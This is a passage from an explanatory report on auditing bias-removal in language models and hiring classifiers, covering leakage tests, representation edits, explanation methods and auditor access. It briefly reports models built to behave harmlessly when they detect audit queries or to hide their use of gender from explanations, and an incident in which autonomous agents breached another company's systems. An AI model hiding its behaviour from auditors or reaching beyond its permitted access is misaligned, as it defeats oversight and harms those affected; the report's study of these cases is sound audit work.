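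The fine-tuning data explained much more of the disparities than the model's pronoun associations did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A change in the model's pronoun associations as large as the one SentDebias made for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. But balancing the pronouns in the fine-tuning data did not help either, and the disparities with and without balancing had a correlation of 0.94.

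Results from a second task, detecting toxic comments, suggest why. Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. The disparities after this removal had a correlation of 0.93 with the original disparities when the model had been pre-trained on general text, but only 0.09 when it had not. The pre-trained model had evidently learned associations that editing the fine-tuning data did not remove.

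Orgad and colleagues worked in the opposite order. They debiased the fine-tuning data, then used the compression score described earlier to measure how easily a probe could extract gender from the model. In coreference resolution, the compression score explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, while CEAT, a version of WEAT for language models, explained 25%.

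For predicting occupations, compression explained only 5% of the variation in how closely gender gaps followed the share of women in each profession, but 30% after the researchers retrained the classification layer on the original data. One likely reason is that some of the first classifiers had learned to ignore gender information that the retrained ones used.

Lower compression did not always mean fairer decisions. Removing names and gendered words from the training data gave much lower compression than balancing the data. But after the researchers retrained the classification layer, the correlation between gender gaps and the share of women was about the same for both methods, at 0.71 for removal and 0.70 for balancing.

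The relationship also depends on the text used for the internal test. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the occupation analysis but measured compression on a different data set, and the relationship disappeared (*r*² = 0.025). An auditor who wants to predict how a system will treat applicants should therefore measure leakage on résumés from the same applicant pool, not on generic test sentences.

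### Fairer results with the attribute still present

Some removal methods make decisions fairer without removing the attribute. For their 2021 paper *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on income records and images of handwritten digits. In the images, even digits stood for eligible applicants, and the background colour, red or blue, was the protected attribute. This let the researchers control how strongly colour and eligibility were related.

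Reddy and colleagues tested seven variants of three debiasing methods, most of them based on adversarial training. The methods reduced bias in the predictions, but information about the protected attribute remained in the representations. They attribute the fairer results to training objectives that balance the groups. But accuracy for the disadvantaged group and the fairness scores both fell when that group was rare in the training data.

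The reported scores are optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best settings separately for each measure. A method's best accuracy and best fairness scores may therefore come from different models.

### Associations and decisions in large language models

Many developers now adapt large language models by prompting them, which leaves their weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that a model's biases before and after prompting are closely related. They gave models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. If a model chooses "engineer" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its bias for that occupation is 30 percentage points.

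Across 40 occupations, this bias in a model's ordinary text continuations had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the bias in its answers to a prompt, in all four models tested. For question answering, the correlation ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status. Prompting could still change the amount of bias a lot. In Llama 3 70B, it reduced the average from 22.0% to 9.9%, although the pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same.

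*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a different result for eight newer models. In one test, each model had to divide 100 points among social status levels based on a Chilean surname. In another, it had to score applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same qualifications presented under different surnames.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones, but its scores for applicants with the two kinds of surname differed by only 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had a much weaker association (7.0 points) but the largest effect on decisions relative to the spread of its scores (0.095 standard deviations). In five of the eight models, any effect was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations.

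Across models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible. Almost all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little variation to correlate with association.

The two studies' results may differ because the models had different amounts of evidence. In the second, every applicant's profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence. In the first, half the sentences were ambiguous about whom the pronoun referred to. With a prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7% on the ambiguous sentences and 7.3% on the clear ones. If hiring follows the same pattern, an audit that uses only clearly strong or weak applicants could miss bias against borderline ones.

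Both studies compared one kind of output with another. Neither examined the models' internal representations, so they do not show what would happen if a developer removed the attribute from those representations.

### Testing whether a model uses the attribute

An auditor can test whether a model uses gender by removing gender from the representation and checking whether the decisions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) because a probe shows only what a representation contains.

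Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *g* for gender and *k* for skill, and the employer's model computes the score 2*k*. A probe can recover gender perfectly from *g*, but replacing *g* with a constant changes no one's score. If the model instead computes 2*k* + 0.5*g*, the probe's result is the same, but replacing *g* changes scores.

In a real model, gender information is spread over many directions, and deleting any set of directions could disrupt the decisions. The auditor therefore deletes the same number of random directions as a baseline. If deleting 20 gender directions reverses 12% of invitations and deleting 20 random ones reverses 1%, the model probably relies on something in the gender directions. If both reverse about 12%, the cause is more likely general damage to the representation.

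Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. A probe's success in detecting an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

The random baseline does not rule out every other explanation for a change in invitations. Kumar and colleagues showed that a direction a classifier chooses for gender can also contain information about skill, so invitations may change because the model lost that information. Unchanged invitations are also inconclusive if the eraser left some gender information behind. The result applies only to the model tested.

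### Editing a model that screens résumés

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that changing representations can make decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. Each résumé appeared several times with the same qualifications but different names and pronouns, which indicated whether the applicant was Black or white and male or female. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

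The researchers first tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a test with little information about the job, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all the models and settings, average gaps reached 12 points.

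Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed it.

The effects of other changes to the prompt were hard to predict. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this last test, so the researchers replaced it with an earlier version. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender.

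Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal representations of four models whose weights are public. For each layer, they averaged the representations of text about each group and calculated the difference between the two averages. They divided each number in this difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction *u*. The edit replaces each representation *v* with

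*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*.

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If men's representations average 3 along *u* and women's average 1, *b* is 2, and the edit moves every representation to 2. The researchers applied this edit for race and gender in every layer, at every word or word fragment, while the model processed the résumé.

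The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced them when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Before the edit, models favoured applicants who listed historically Black colleges such as Howard University. The researchers had computed the directions from separate artificial examples that stated demographic information explicitly, so the reduction suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

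The table shows the drop in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the change in the share of applicants the models would interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

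Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point increase for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups are equally large, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate adds only 6 points to the overall rate. Closing two such gaps, one for race and one for gender, would add at most 12 points. The edit must therefore also have raised this model's interview rate in some other way. An employer that uses such an edit should check which applicants the model now accepts, as well as whether the groups' rates match.

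The study measured interview rates, not leakage, so it does not show that the edit removes race or gender from the representations. Its stated aim was to stop these attributes from affecting decisions, not to remove every demographic concept. Unlike LEACE, the edit does not generally make the group averages equal, even on the data used to fit it. For example, if the averages of two groups differ by 1 on each of two dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 2, they still differ by 0.2 and 0.4 after the edit. A linear attacker might therefore still recover the attribute, although the decisions are much fairer.

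The experiments covered two racial groups, two genders and one occupational field, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The models tested are no longer current, so an auditor would need to repeat the tests on any newer model.

### Whether bias returns after further training

Karvonen and Marks applied their edit while the model was making decisions, whereas Steed and colleagues debiased a model before training it further. This difference may help explain why only the first approach made decisions much fairer.

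If a vendor releases a fixed set of erased representations, training a new scoring model on them cannot restore information that is no longer there. Fine-tuning the language model itself can restore it, because the model still receives the original résumés. If the employer hired men at a higher rate than women, training the model to predict the employer's decisions rewards it for detecting gender again.

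Experiments give mixed results on how often fine-tuning undoes debiasing. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that debiasing a model once, before fine-tuning it for several tasks, was promising but still faced challenges. *GRADIEND* (2025) proposes a method for changing bias in a trained model and tests it before and after fine-tuning on a language task. GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was fine-tuned after debiasing. In most of the other models, the method added little in either order, and fine-tuning alone had already reduced the measured bias. Debiasing after fine-tuning keeps fine-tuning from undoing it, but the developer must repeat it for each task, and it sometimes slightly reduces accuracy.

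Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, so they build debiasing into the fine-tuning itself.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) measured bias in outcomes after fine-tuning debiased models on three tasks. Its method, which adds training examples with the genders swapped, left less bias than an earlier version of the same approach on one task with BERT and about the same amount in the other five comparisons. The comparisons don't show how much of the original improvement remained after fine-tuning.

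Sivakumar and colleagues compared larger models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuning reduced bias somewhat, but for Mistral and Falcon the biases before and after still had a correlation above 0.98. General fine-tuning therefore may not remove existing biases, even when it reduces them.

### Whether to audit outcomes alone

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend measuring bias directly in the finished application. Unfair decisions harm people whether or not an internal measure detects a problem, and the internal measures they studied did not reliably predict such decisions. They add that building a complete system to test may take no more work than finding an internal measure that predicts its behaviour.

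This is a strong argument when an employer wants to check one finished system. The employer can submit matched résumés and compare the decisions without knowing whether an attacker could recover gender from the representation. If the decisions are fair under realistic conditions, leakage that the system does not use is a secondary concern.

An outcome audit covers only the conditions it tests. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models that passed a simple test failed after the researchers added a company description. Combining four anti-bias instructions, two companies, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity gives 32 conditions, even without varying the job or the applicants. The auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompts and selection rate, and repeat the test when they change.

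A vendor that releases representations for others to use cannot audit most of the decisions that will rely on them, because those decisions have not been made yet. Orgad and colleagues warn that a superficially debiased model can produce unexpected bias when reused for another task, as their retraining experiment suggests. The vendor therefore needs a leakage test or, where possible, a certificate for the representation itself.

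Each employer must still audit its own decisions. The vendor cannot know which applicants the employer will assess, what other information its model will receive or where it will set the cut-off. An employer that fine-tunes the language model must also test it again for leakage before repeating the vendor's claim that gender has been removed.

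## Explaining what a debiasing step changed

Leakage scores and decision gaps measure the result of a debiasing step, but they do not show what the step did to the data. If an employer's invitations change after a vendor debiases its representations, the employer may want to know what information the vendor removed, what useful information was lost with it, and which applicants now get a different result. Nobody can learn this by reading a representation's 512 unlabelled numbers, so researchers have developed several ways to explain the change in terms people can understand.

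### Translating the change back into the original data

*Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps the debiased data in the same form as the original. A neural network computes a vector *w* with one correction for each feature of a person's record *x*, and later models receive *x* + *w*. If an applicant has four years of experience and the correction is +0.5, the scoring model receives 4.5 years. The vendor can train the network with any of the usual debiasing objectives, such as a training adversary.

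They applied the method to the COMPAS data set on reoffending. Before correction, Black defendants had an average of 2.41 prior offences and white defendants 1.58. The network lowered these averages to 2.21 and 1.49, narrowing the gap by 12%. An obvious objection is that the method rewrites people's criminal records. The researchers reply that every method of this kind alters people's data, usually in dimensions that nobody can read, and that a visible change can at least be challenged.

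Some corrections are harder to interpret. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022), three models corrected the records of US law students, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The table gives average scores on the law school admission test.

| Model | Privileged group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 37.7 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
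| AdvDR | 33.1 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| DELTR | 37.3 | 32.1 | 5.2 |
| FairNF | 39.9 | 50.6 | −10.7 |

AdvDR closed 75% of the gap. FairNF reversed the gap and made it larger, yet its rankings were consistently fair. On income data, another model gave both groups negative average capital gains. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the number of layers after the correction matters. AdvDR and DELTR compute their rankings from the corrected record with a single layer, so a higher test score has a simple effect. A model with more layers can learn to use an inflated score to represent something else, in which case the corrected number can no longer be read as a test score.

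Even the simpler models were inconsistent. One AdvDR model narrowed the gap in prior offences by 12% in the shorter paper, but another left it unchanged at 0.70 in the longer paper, which prepared the data differently. An explanation of one trained model may therefore not apply to the next version.

For images, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, produce a debiased picture. Their main model is an invertible network *f*, which turns an image *x* into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. Training divides the list into a part *z*ᵤ, from which an adversary tries and fails to predict gender, and a part *z*_b, which absorbs the gender information. Null-sampling replaces *z*_b with zeros and runs the network backwards:

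*x*ᵤ = *f*⁻¹([*z*ᵤ, 0]).

Zero is a neutral choice because training pushes the average of each number in the list towards it. The network is one-to-one and loses no information, so the removal happens only when the zeros replace *z*_b. Setting *z*ᵤ to zero instead gives a picture of what the method removed.

When colour was the attribute to remove, handwritten digits kept their shapes and lost nearly all their colour. In the CelebA face photographs, removing gender sometimes also changed skin tone, because the two are correlated in the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that they could spot this easily only because the output was an image. They argue that a method that removes gender can reasonably remove lipstick too, but a change in skin tone is harder to justify. An employer could object in the same way if a gender correction also lowered everyone's technical experience.

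However, a neutral-looking picture is weak evidence that gender has been removed. Gender could remain in faint patterns that people do not notice but a classifier can use, so the auditor still has to train attackers to predict gender from *z*ᵤ or from the pictures.

### Comparing saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) compared these maps before and after debiasing. They trained an image model to detect smiling in CelebA photographs, selected so that smiling correlated with wearing a necktie. They treated the necktie as the protected attribute because it can reveal that someone is a man.

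Their simplest measure is the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside a rectangle around the necktie. If the pixels of a map add up to 200 and those in the rectangle to 40, the share is 0.20. Another measure averages the change in each pixel of the rectangle:

ADR = (1/|*R*|) Σ (relevance before − relevance after),

where the sum runs over the |*R*| pixels in the rectangle. A positive value means that the necktie became less important.

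Adjusting the decision threshold did not change the relevance maps, as expected, because it alters only the final cut-off. Fine-tuning with an adversary moved some relevance away from the necktie. The largest visible shifts came from two ClArC methods, which suppress a chosen concept in the model's internal representations. They reduced the model's accuracy somewhat but also narrowed the equalized odds gap, even though they do not optimise any fairness measure.

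Saliency maps can therefore distinguish a model that has stopped relying on the necktie from one that only has a new cut-off. But the average change can be misleading when relevance can be positive or negative. If a necktie pixel goes from +2 to −2, it counts as strongly against smiling as it used to count in favor, yet the formula gives a large improvement. In the original model, neckties did have strongly negative relevance in photographs of smiling people who wore them. An auditor should also compare the absolute values.

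The method also requires the attribute to occupy a particular part of the image. An auditor can draw a box around a necktie, but not around gender, which may affect the whole face. A map explains only one model's prediction, so it does not show whether a different model could still detect the necktie from the same representation.

### Naming the removed concepts

Other methods divide the representation into parts, label each part and delete some of them. TaCo, from Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, does this for a RoBERTa model that predicts occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios. If *A* is a table with one row per biography, singular value decomposition approximates it as

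*A* ≈ *UW*.

The 20 columns of *U*, called concepts, capture as much of the variation in *A* as 20 columns can. *W* converts them back into representations. TaCo removes a concept by deleting its column from *U* and the matching row from *W*.

TaCo varies each concept and measures how much the outputs of a gender classifier and an occupation classifier change. It then deletes concepts, starting with those that matter much more for gender than for occupation. To describe a concept, it hides words in the biographies and records which ones affect the concept most.

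| Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | Words such as "she" and "his" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | Occupations with few men or few women, such as dietitian and software engineer |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | Professors, a fairly balanced group |

Removing one concept lowered the accuracy of gender predictions from 96% to 82.3%, but lowered occupation accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.3%. The table also shows that deleting concept 8 would remove more gender information, but also information that helps to identify dietitians. Occupation accuracy began to fall after about 12 removals.

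Gender could still be predicted with 82.3% accuracy from the columns that Jourdan and colleagues kept, so their argument that no model can recover what they delete may be true of a deleted column but is not true of gender. Even after four removals, the accuracy was 79.4%, about the same as the 79.8% they got by deleting explicit gender words from the biographies and retraining the model. The occupation label alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so most of the gender information that remained was not inferred from occupation.

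Twenty concepts are few for a language model, and each may mix several ideas. A sparse autoencoder separates a representation into many more parts. This network learns to rebuild each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Since only a few features are active at once, people can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

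*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, which uses these features to edit a classifier. SHIFT finds the features with the most influence on the classifier's output. A person then reads example texts for each feature and picks out the features that are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT sets those to zero. Suppose a score adds 1 × a feature for nursing qualifications and 0.5 × a feature for female pronouns. An applicant with values of 3 and 2 scores 4. If SHIFT sets the pronoun feature to zero, the applicant scores 3, because that feature had contributed 1 point.

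Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the edited classifier was much better at predicting profession and relied much less on gender. SHIFT did not need balanced training data because it relied on a person's judgement to separate gender from profession.

SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned this procedure into an automatic score. It ranks features by their influence on a probe for the unwanted attribute, deletes the highest-ranked ones and measures how much the classifier improves. The score makes autoencoders easy to compare, but it leaves out the human judgment of what each feature means, which is what explains the edit. Neither version guarantees that the attribute is gone from the representation. Gender, for example, may be spread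 over features that were not deleted, or over the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

With text, an auditor can also identify the words that influence a model's predictions. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues trained a scoring tool on synthetic résumés whose scores they had deliberately biased against women. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to list the most influential words by gender and job sector. The women's lists included "husband", "children" and "family". In the education sector, the women's list included "psychology" and "health", and the men's included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers masked the names and words like these, then retrained the tool on the same biased scores.

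The table shows results for a BERT-based tool that shortlisted 500 people. The last two columns give the share of the best-qualified men and women, as judged by the unbiased scores, who made the list.

| Training | Women on the shortlist | Best-qualified men included | Best-qualified women included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
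| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased scores, training adversary | 45.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% |

Masking brought the shortlist close to balance, and an employer can read the list of words withheld from the tool. The list also shows that masking may remove useful information, such as "economics" for a teaching job. The training adversary gave better recall for both groups but produced no such list. In a two-dimensional plot of its representations, men and women still formed separate clusters within each job sector. Peña and colleagues do not report training a new attacker to predict gender from these representations, but the plot suggests that one would have succeeded.

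### Whose results change

None of these methods identifies the people affected. Laugel (2023), in *When Mitigating Bias is Unfair*, illustrates the problem with a company that uses a model to decide on promotions. Suppose the model promotes four of five men and two of five women, and all ten decisions match the company's records. The company could close the gap by changing two decisions in any of these ways:

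| Change | Men promoted | Women promoted | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote one more woman and one fewer man | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 0 |
| Promote two more women | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 |
| Promote two fewer men | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 0 |

The accuracy and the gap are the same each time, but the number of promotions ranges from four to eight. The scores also give no reason for choosing one man over another.

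Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how often this happens by comparing an ordinary neural network with debiased replacements on five data sets and recording whose predictions changed. Their framework, FRAME, consists of five audit questions. The right-hand column gives results for methods that aim at equal acceptance rates on the Adult income data, where a positive prediction means a high income.

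| Audit question | Findings on Adult |
|---|---|
| How many people were affected? | Between 8.6% and 18.9%, depending on the method |
| How many changes were positive and how many negative? | Most methods mainly moved men to the negative class. With one method, over 37% of changes did nothing to narrow the gap |
| What happened to the acceptance rate? | It was about 17% with one method and 9% with another |
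| Who was affected? | Two methods changed the results of women who differed in marital status and education |
| Is the model still unfair to some subgroups? | Among people under 26, the lower acceptance rate was less than half the higher one for most methods |

FRAME has no correct answers or pass mark. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies might reject a method because of its acceptance rate, and another that has carefully tested its old model might prefer the method that changes the fewest decisions.

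Krco and colleagues measured how much the methods overlapped by dividing the number of people whose predictions every method changed by the number whose predictions at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9% on all five data sets, and below 2% for the equal-acceptance methods on the Credit data.

One method that changes very few predictions is enough to keep the overlap among all five low. On Credit, one method changed 0.42% of predictions and another 18.41%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2.3% even if everyone affected by the first was also affected by the second. On Adult, the same calculation allows up to 45%, so the low overlap there does reflect real differences in who was affected. Two methods could still overlap by 9% or more, because the reported figure counts only people affected by all five.

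The methods' scores were not always similar either. The table gives results for the Adult dataset. The parity ratio is the lower group acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 100% means equal rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Predictions changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 36.0% | – | – |
| LFR (debiased representation) | 81.7% | 93.2% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
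| Adversarial training | 83.2% | 92.7% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| ROC (changes uncertain predictions) | 82.3% | 90.4% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| EGR (constrained training) | 77.0% | 90.6% | 18.9% | 0.06% |

EGR was several points less accurate than the other three methods, so an employer would have had a reason to reject it. Those three were within 1.5 points of each other, and choosing among them on scores alone would have been close to arbitrary for the people affected.

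The last column shows that retraining the same method also changes who is affected. Of the people affected in an average run of LFR, only about a fifth were affected in every run. The patterns in marital status and education also did not recur after retraining. A vendor's explanation of who is affected should therefore describe the exact version it releases, and the vendor should repeat the comparison after each retraining. The original model was unsure about many of the people affected, which suggests that borderline applicants are the most exposed to this chance variation between runs.

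### Testing the explanations

An explanation can be wrong, so an auditor needs evidence that it tracks bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations do this in hate speech detection. It used 16 variants of methods that score each word's contribution to a prediction. Occlusion, for example, removes a word and records how the prediction changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word's representation.

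To measure bias independently, they replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". If a comment's probability of being toxic falls from 0.80 to 0.60 after the replacement, its individual unfairness is 0.20. A useful explanation should give the group word a high score in comments like this one.

The best methods identified the more biased predictions. On 4,000 comments that mention race, the researchers flagged the half in which a gradient method gave the most weight to the word naming the racial group. The average individual unfairness of predictions by the language model Qwen3-4B was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. Asking a language model to judge whether predictions were biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and these were less biased on average than the others. The larger GPT-OSS-120B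 flagged 399 predictions, which averaged 4.42 points of unfairness, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

The results depended heavily on the explanation method. Occlusion worked best for BERT, and gradient methods that measured only the size of a word's effect worked best for Qwen3-4B. Variants that also had to determine the effect's direction did much worse.

The same explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased models by the average weight each model gave to group words, then compared this ranking with the models' individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on a validation set, which ranked the prompted language models perfectly. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model distributes weight among words, so a score of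 0.3 may mean different things in two models. This seriously limits comparisons between explanations from before and after a debiasing step.

Explanations did help to train fairer models. The researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

*L* = *L*_task + α·*L*_debias,

where *L*_debias is the average weight on group words and α sets the strength of the penalty. This consistently reduced differences between groups in false negative rates, often with little loss of accuracy, though not every fairness measure improved in every setting. Earlier work had found such penalties less useful, perhaps because it chose α for accuracy alone, whereas this study also took fairness into account.

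A penalty on the explanation can also train a model to use a feature without the explanation revealing it. Several papers demonstrated this in 2020. Slack and colleagues targeted LIME and SHAP, which explain a model by querying it with artificially altered records. Their classifier detected such records and applied a harmless rule to them, but discriminated on real ones. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to place little attention on gendered words while still using them. Dimanov and colleagues used a little extra training to make a protected attribute look unimportant while barely changing the models' predictions.

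Wang and colleagues repeated their bias detection test on the models they trained with a penalty. Attention-based explanations became much worse at finding biased predictions, especially when the penalty also used attention. Occlusion and most gradient methods based on magnitude still worked. An auditor should find out which explanation method, if any, the vendor used in training and choose a different kind for the audit. This may not be enough against a vendor that set out to deceive, because the models in this test were trained to be fairer, not to fool it.

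The study also covers only words that name a group explicitly. It provides no evidence that such explanations would reveal a proxy like *Fachkraft*, which an auditor would not know to look for.

### Using explanations alongside leakage tests

A table of average corrections can show that the gap between groups has closed even when leakage is unchanged, because groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart, as in the earlier example with *a* and *b*. Similarly, in the correction-vector experiments, Cerrato and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the protected attribute and found that debiasing had reduced leakage very little, as measured by AUROC. They recommend AUROC for future evaluations because earlier work relied mostly on accuracy.

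An explanation is most useful when it leads to another test. Suppose an attacker reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on the vendor's representations, and an explanation identifies the word "husband" as a source of the leakage. The auditor can mask that word, recompute the representations and train the attacker again. If the AUROC falls to 0.55, most of the leakage came from that word, and the vendor knows what to fix. If it stays at 0.70, the word is at most a minor or redundant source.

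The auditor can check side effects in the same way. If null-sampling suggests that skin tone changes with gender, the auditor can probe for skin tone before and after debiasing to measure how much of that information was lost. Neither a leakage score nor a list of removed concepts shows who is affected, so the auditor has to run the old and new models on the same applicants and compare the decisions one by one.

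## Records and access an outside auditor needs

Which claims an auditor can test depends on what the vendor and the employer provide. For example, comparing an employer's old and new decisions requires both sets.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as representations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers contextual information, such as code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

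| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| This model's decisions have a small parity gap | Decisions and gender labels for real applicants |
| The attackers tried cannot recover gender | Representations and gender labels for people whose data the vendor did not use to fit the eraser |
| They cannot recover it among people with the same task label | The same, plus task labels |
| The eraser makes the group averages equal | The eraser and its fitting data, with gender labels |
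| A certificate limits every later model | The encoder, the estimation data with gender labels, and evidence that the vendor fixed the encoder first |
| The scoring model does not use gender | A way to edit representations and rerun the model |
| Gender stays hidden after fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model |

An auditor can run a leakage test without the model's weights, because a file of representations with gender labels is enough to train attackers. But the file does not prove that customers receive the same representations. An auditor who can also submit résumés to the encoder can check this and choose which applicants' résumés to test.

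Vendors often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest a service that runs the auditor's tests on the vendor's servers without letting anyone copy the weights, or a secure room at the vendor's offices, backed by confidentiality agreements. Working on site does not guarantee useful access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an outside investigation at OpenAI after the company's autonomous agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

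### What outputs cannot show

If a model uses only the representation, any gender information in its decisions must also be in the representation, but the representation can contain gender information that the decisions don't reveal. For example, if invitation rates for men and women differ by five percentage points, an attacker who sees only the invitations can predict gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.525, even if everyone's gender can be recovered from the representation. An auditor can therefore use outputs to refute a claim that gender cannot be recovered from the representation, but not to support it.

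In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) audited debiased classifiers by training an attacker to infer a protected attribute from a classifier's outputs. They trained it on a separate set of people whose attributes they knew, and adjusted its cut-off for unequal group sizes. Across five data sets and two debiasing methods, how much the outputs revealed about the attribute varied widely with the groups' shares of the data. An auditor can run this test without access to the model's internals, but needs labels for the protected attribute.

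Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of internal access with a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for signs of tailoring. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal representations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring. In practice, the auditor can report only that the classifiers they tried failed.

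Some auditors consider black-box access sufficient. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional black-box auditor, dismisses the paper as academics writing about work done mostly outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and notes that it works for any kind of model.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support black-box auditing of claims about a model's decisions. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained other networks to estimate each classifier's parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest of these networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A parity gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate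 it, but they are not enough to test a claim about what a representation contains.

### What the documentation of debiasing methods records

An auditor also needs to know what the debiasing step was supposed to do. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five software toolkits. They found an explicit statement of whether the method guarantees fairness for only five methods. An expert could work out the answer for ten more, but they found no answer for the other five. They also could not find what kinds of protected attribute 13 of the methods handle, such as attributes with more than two categories.

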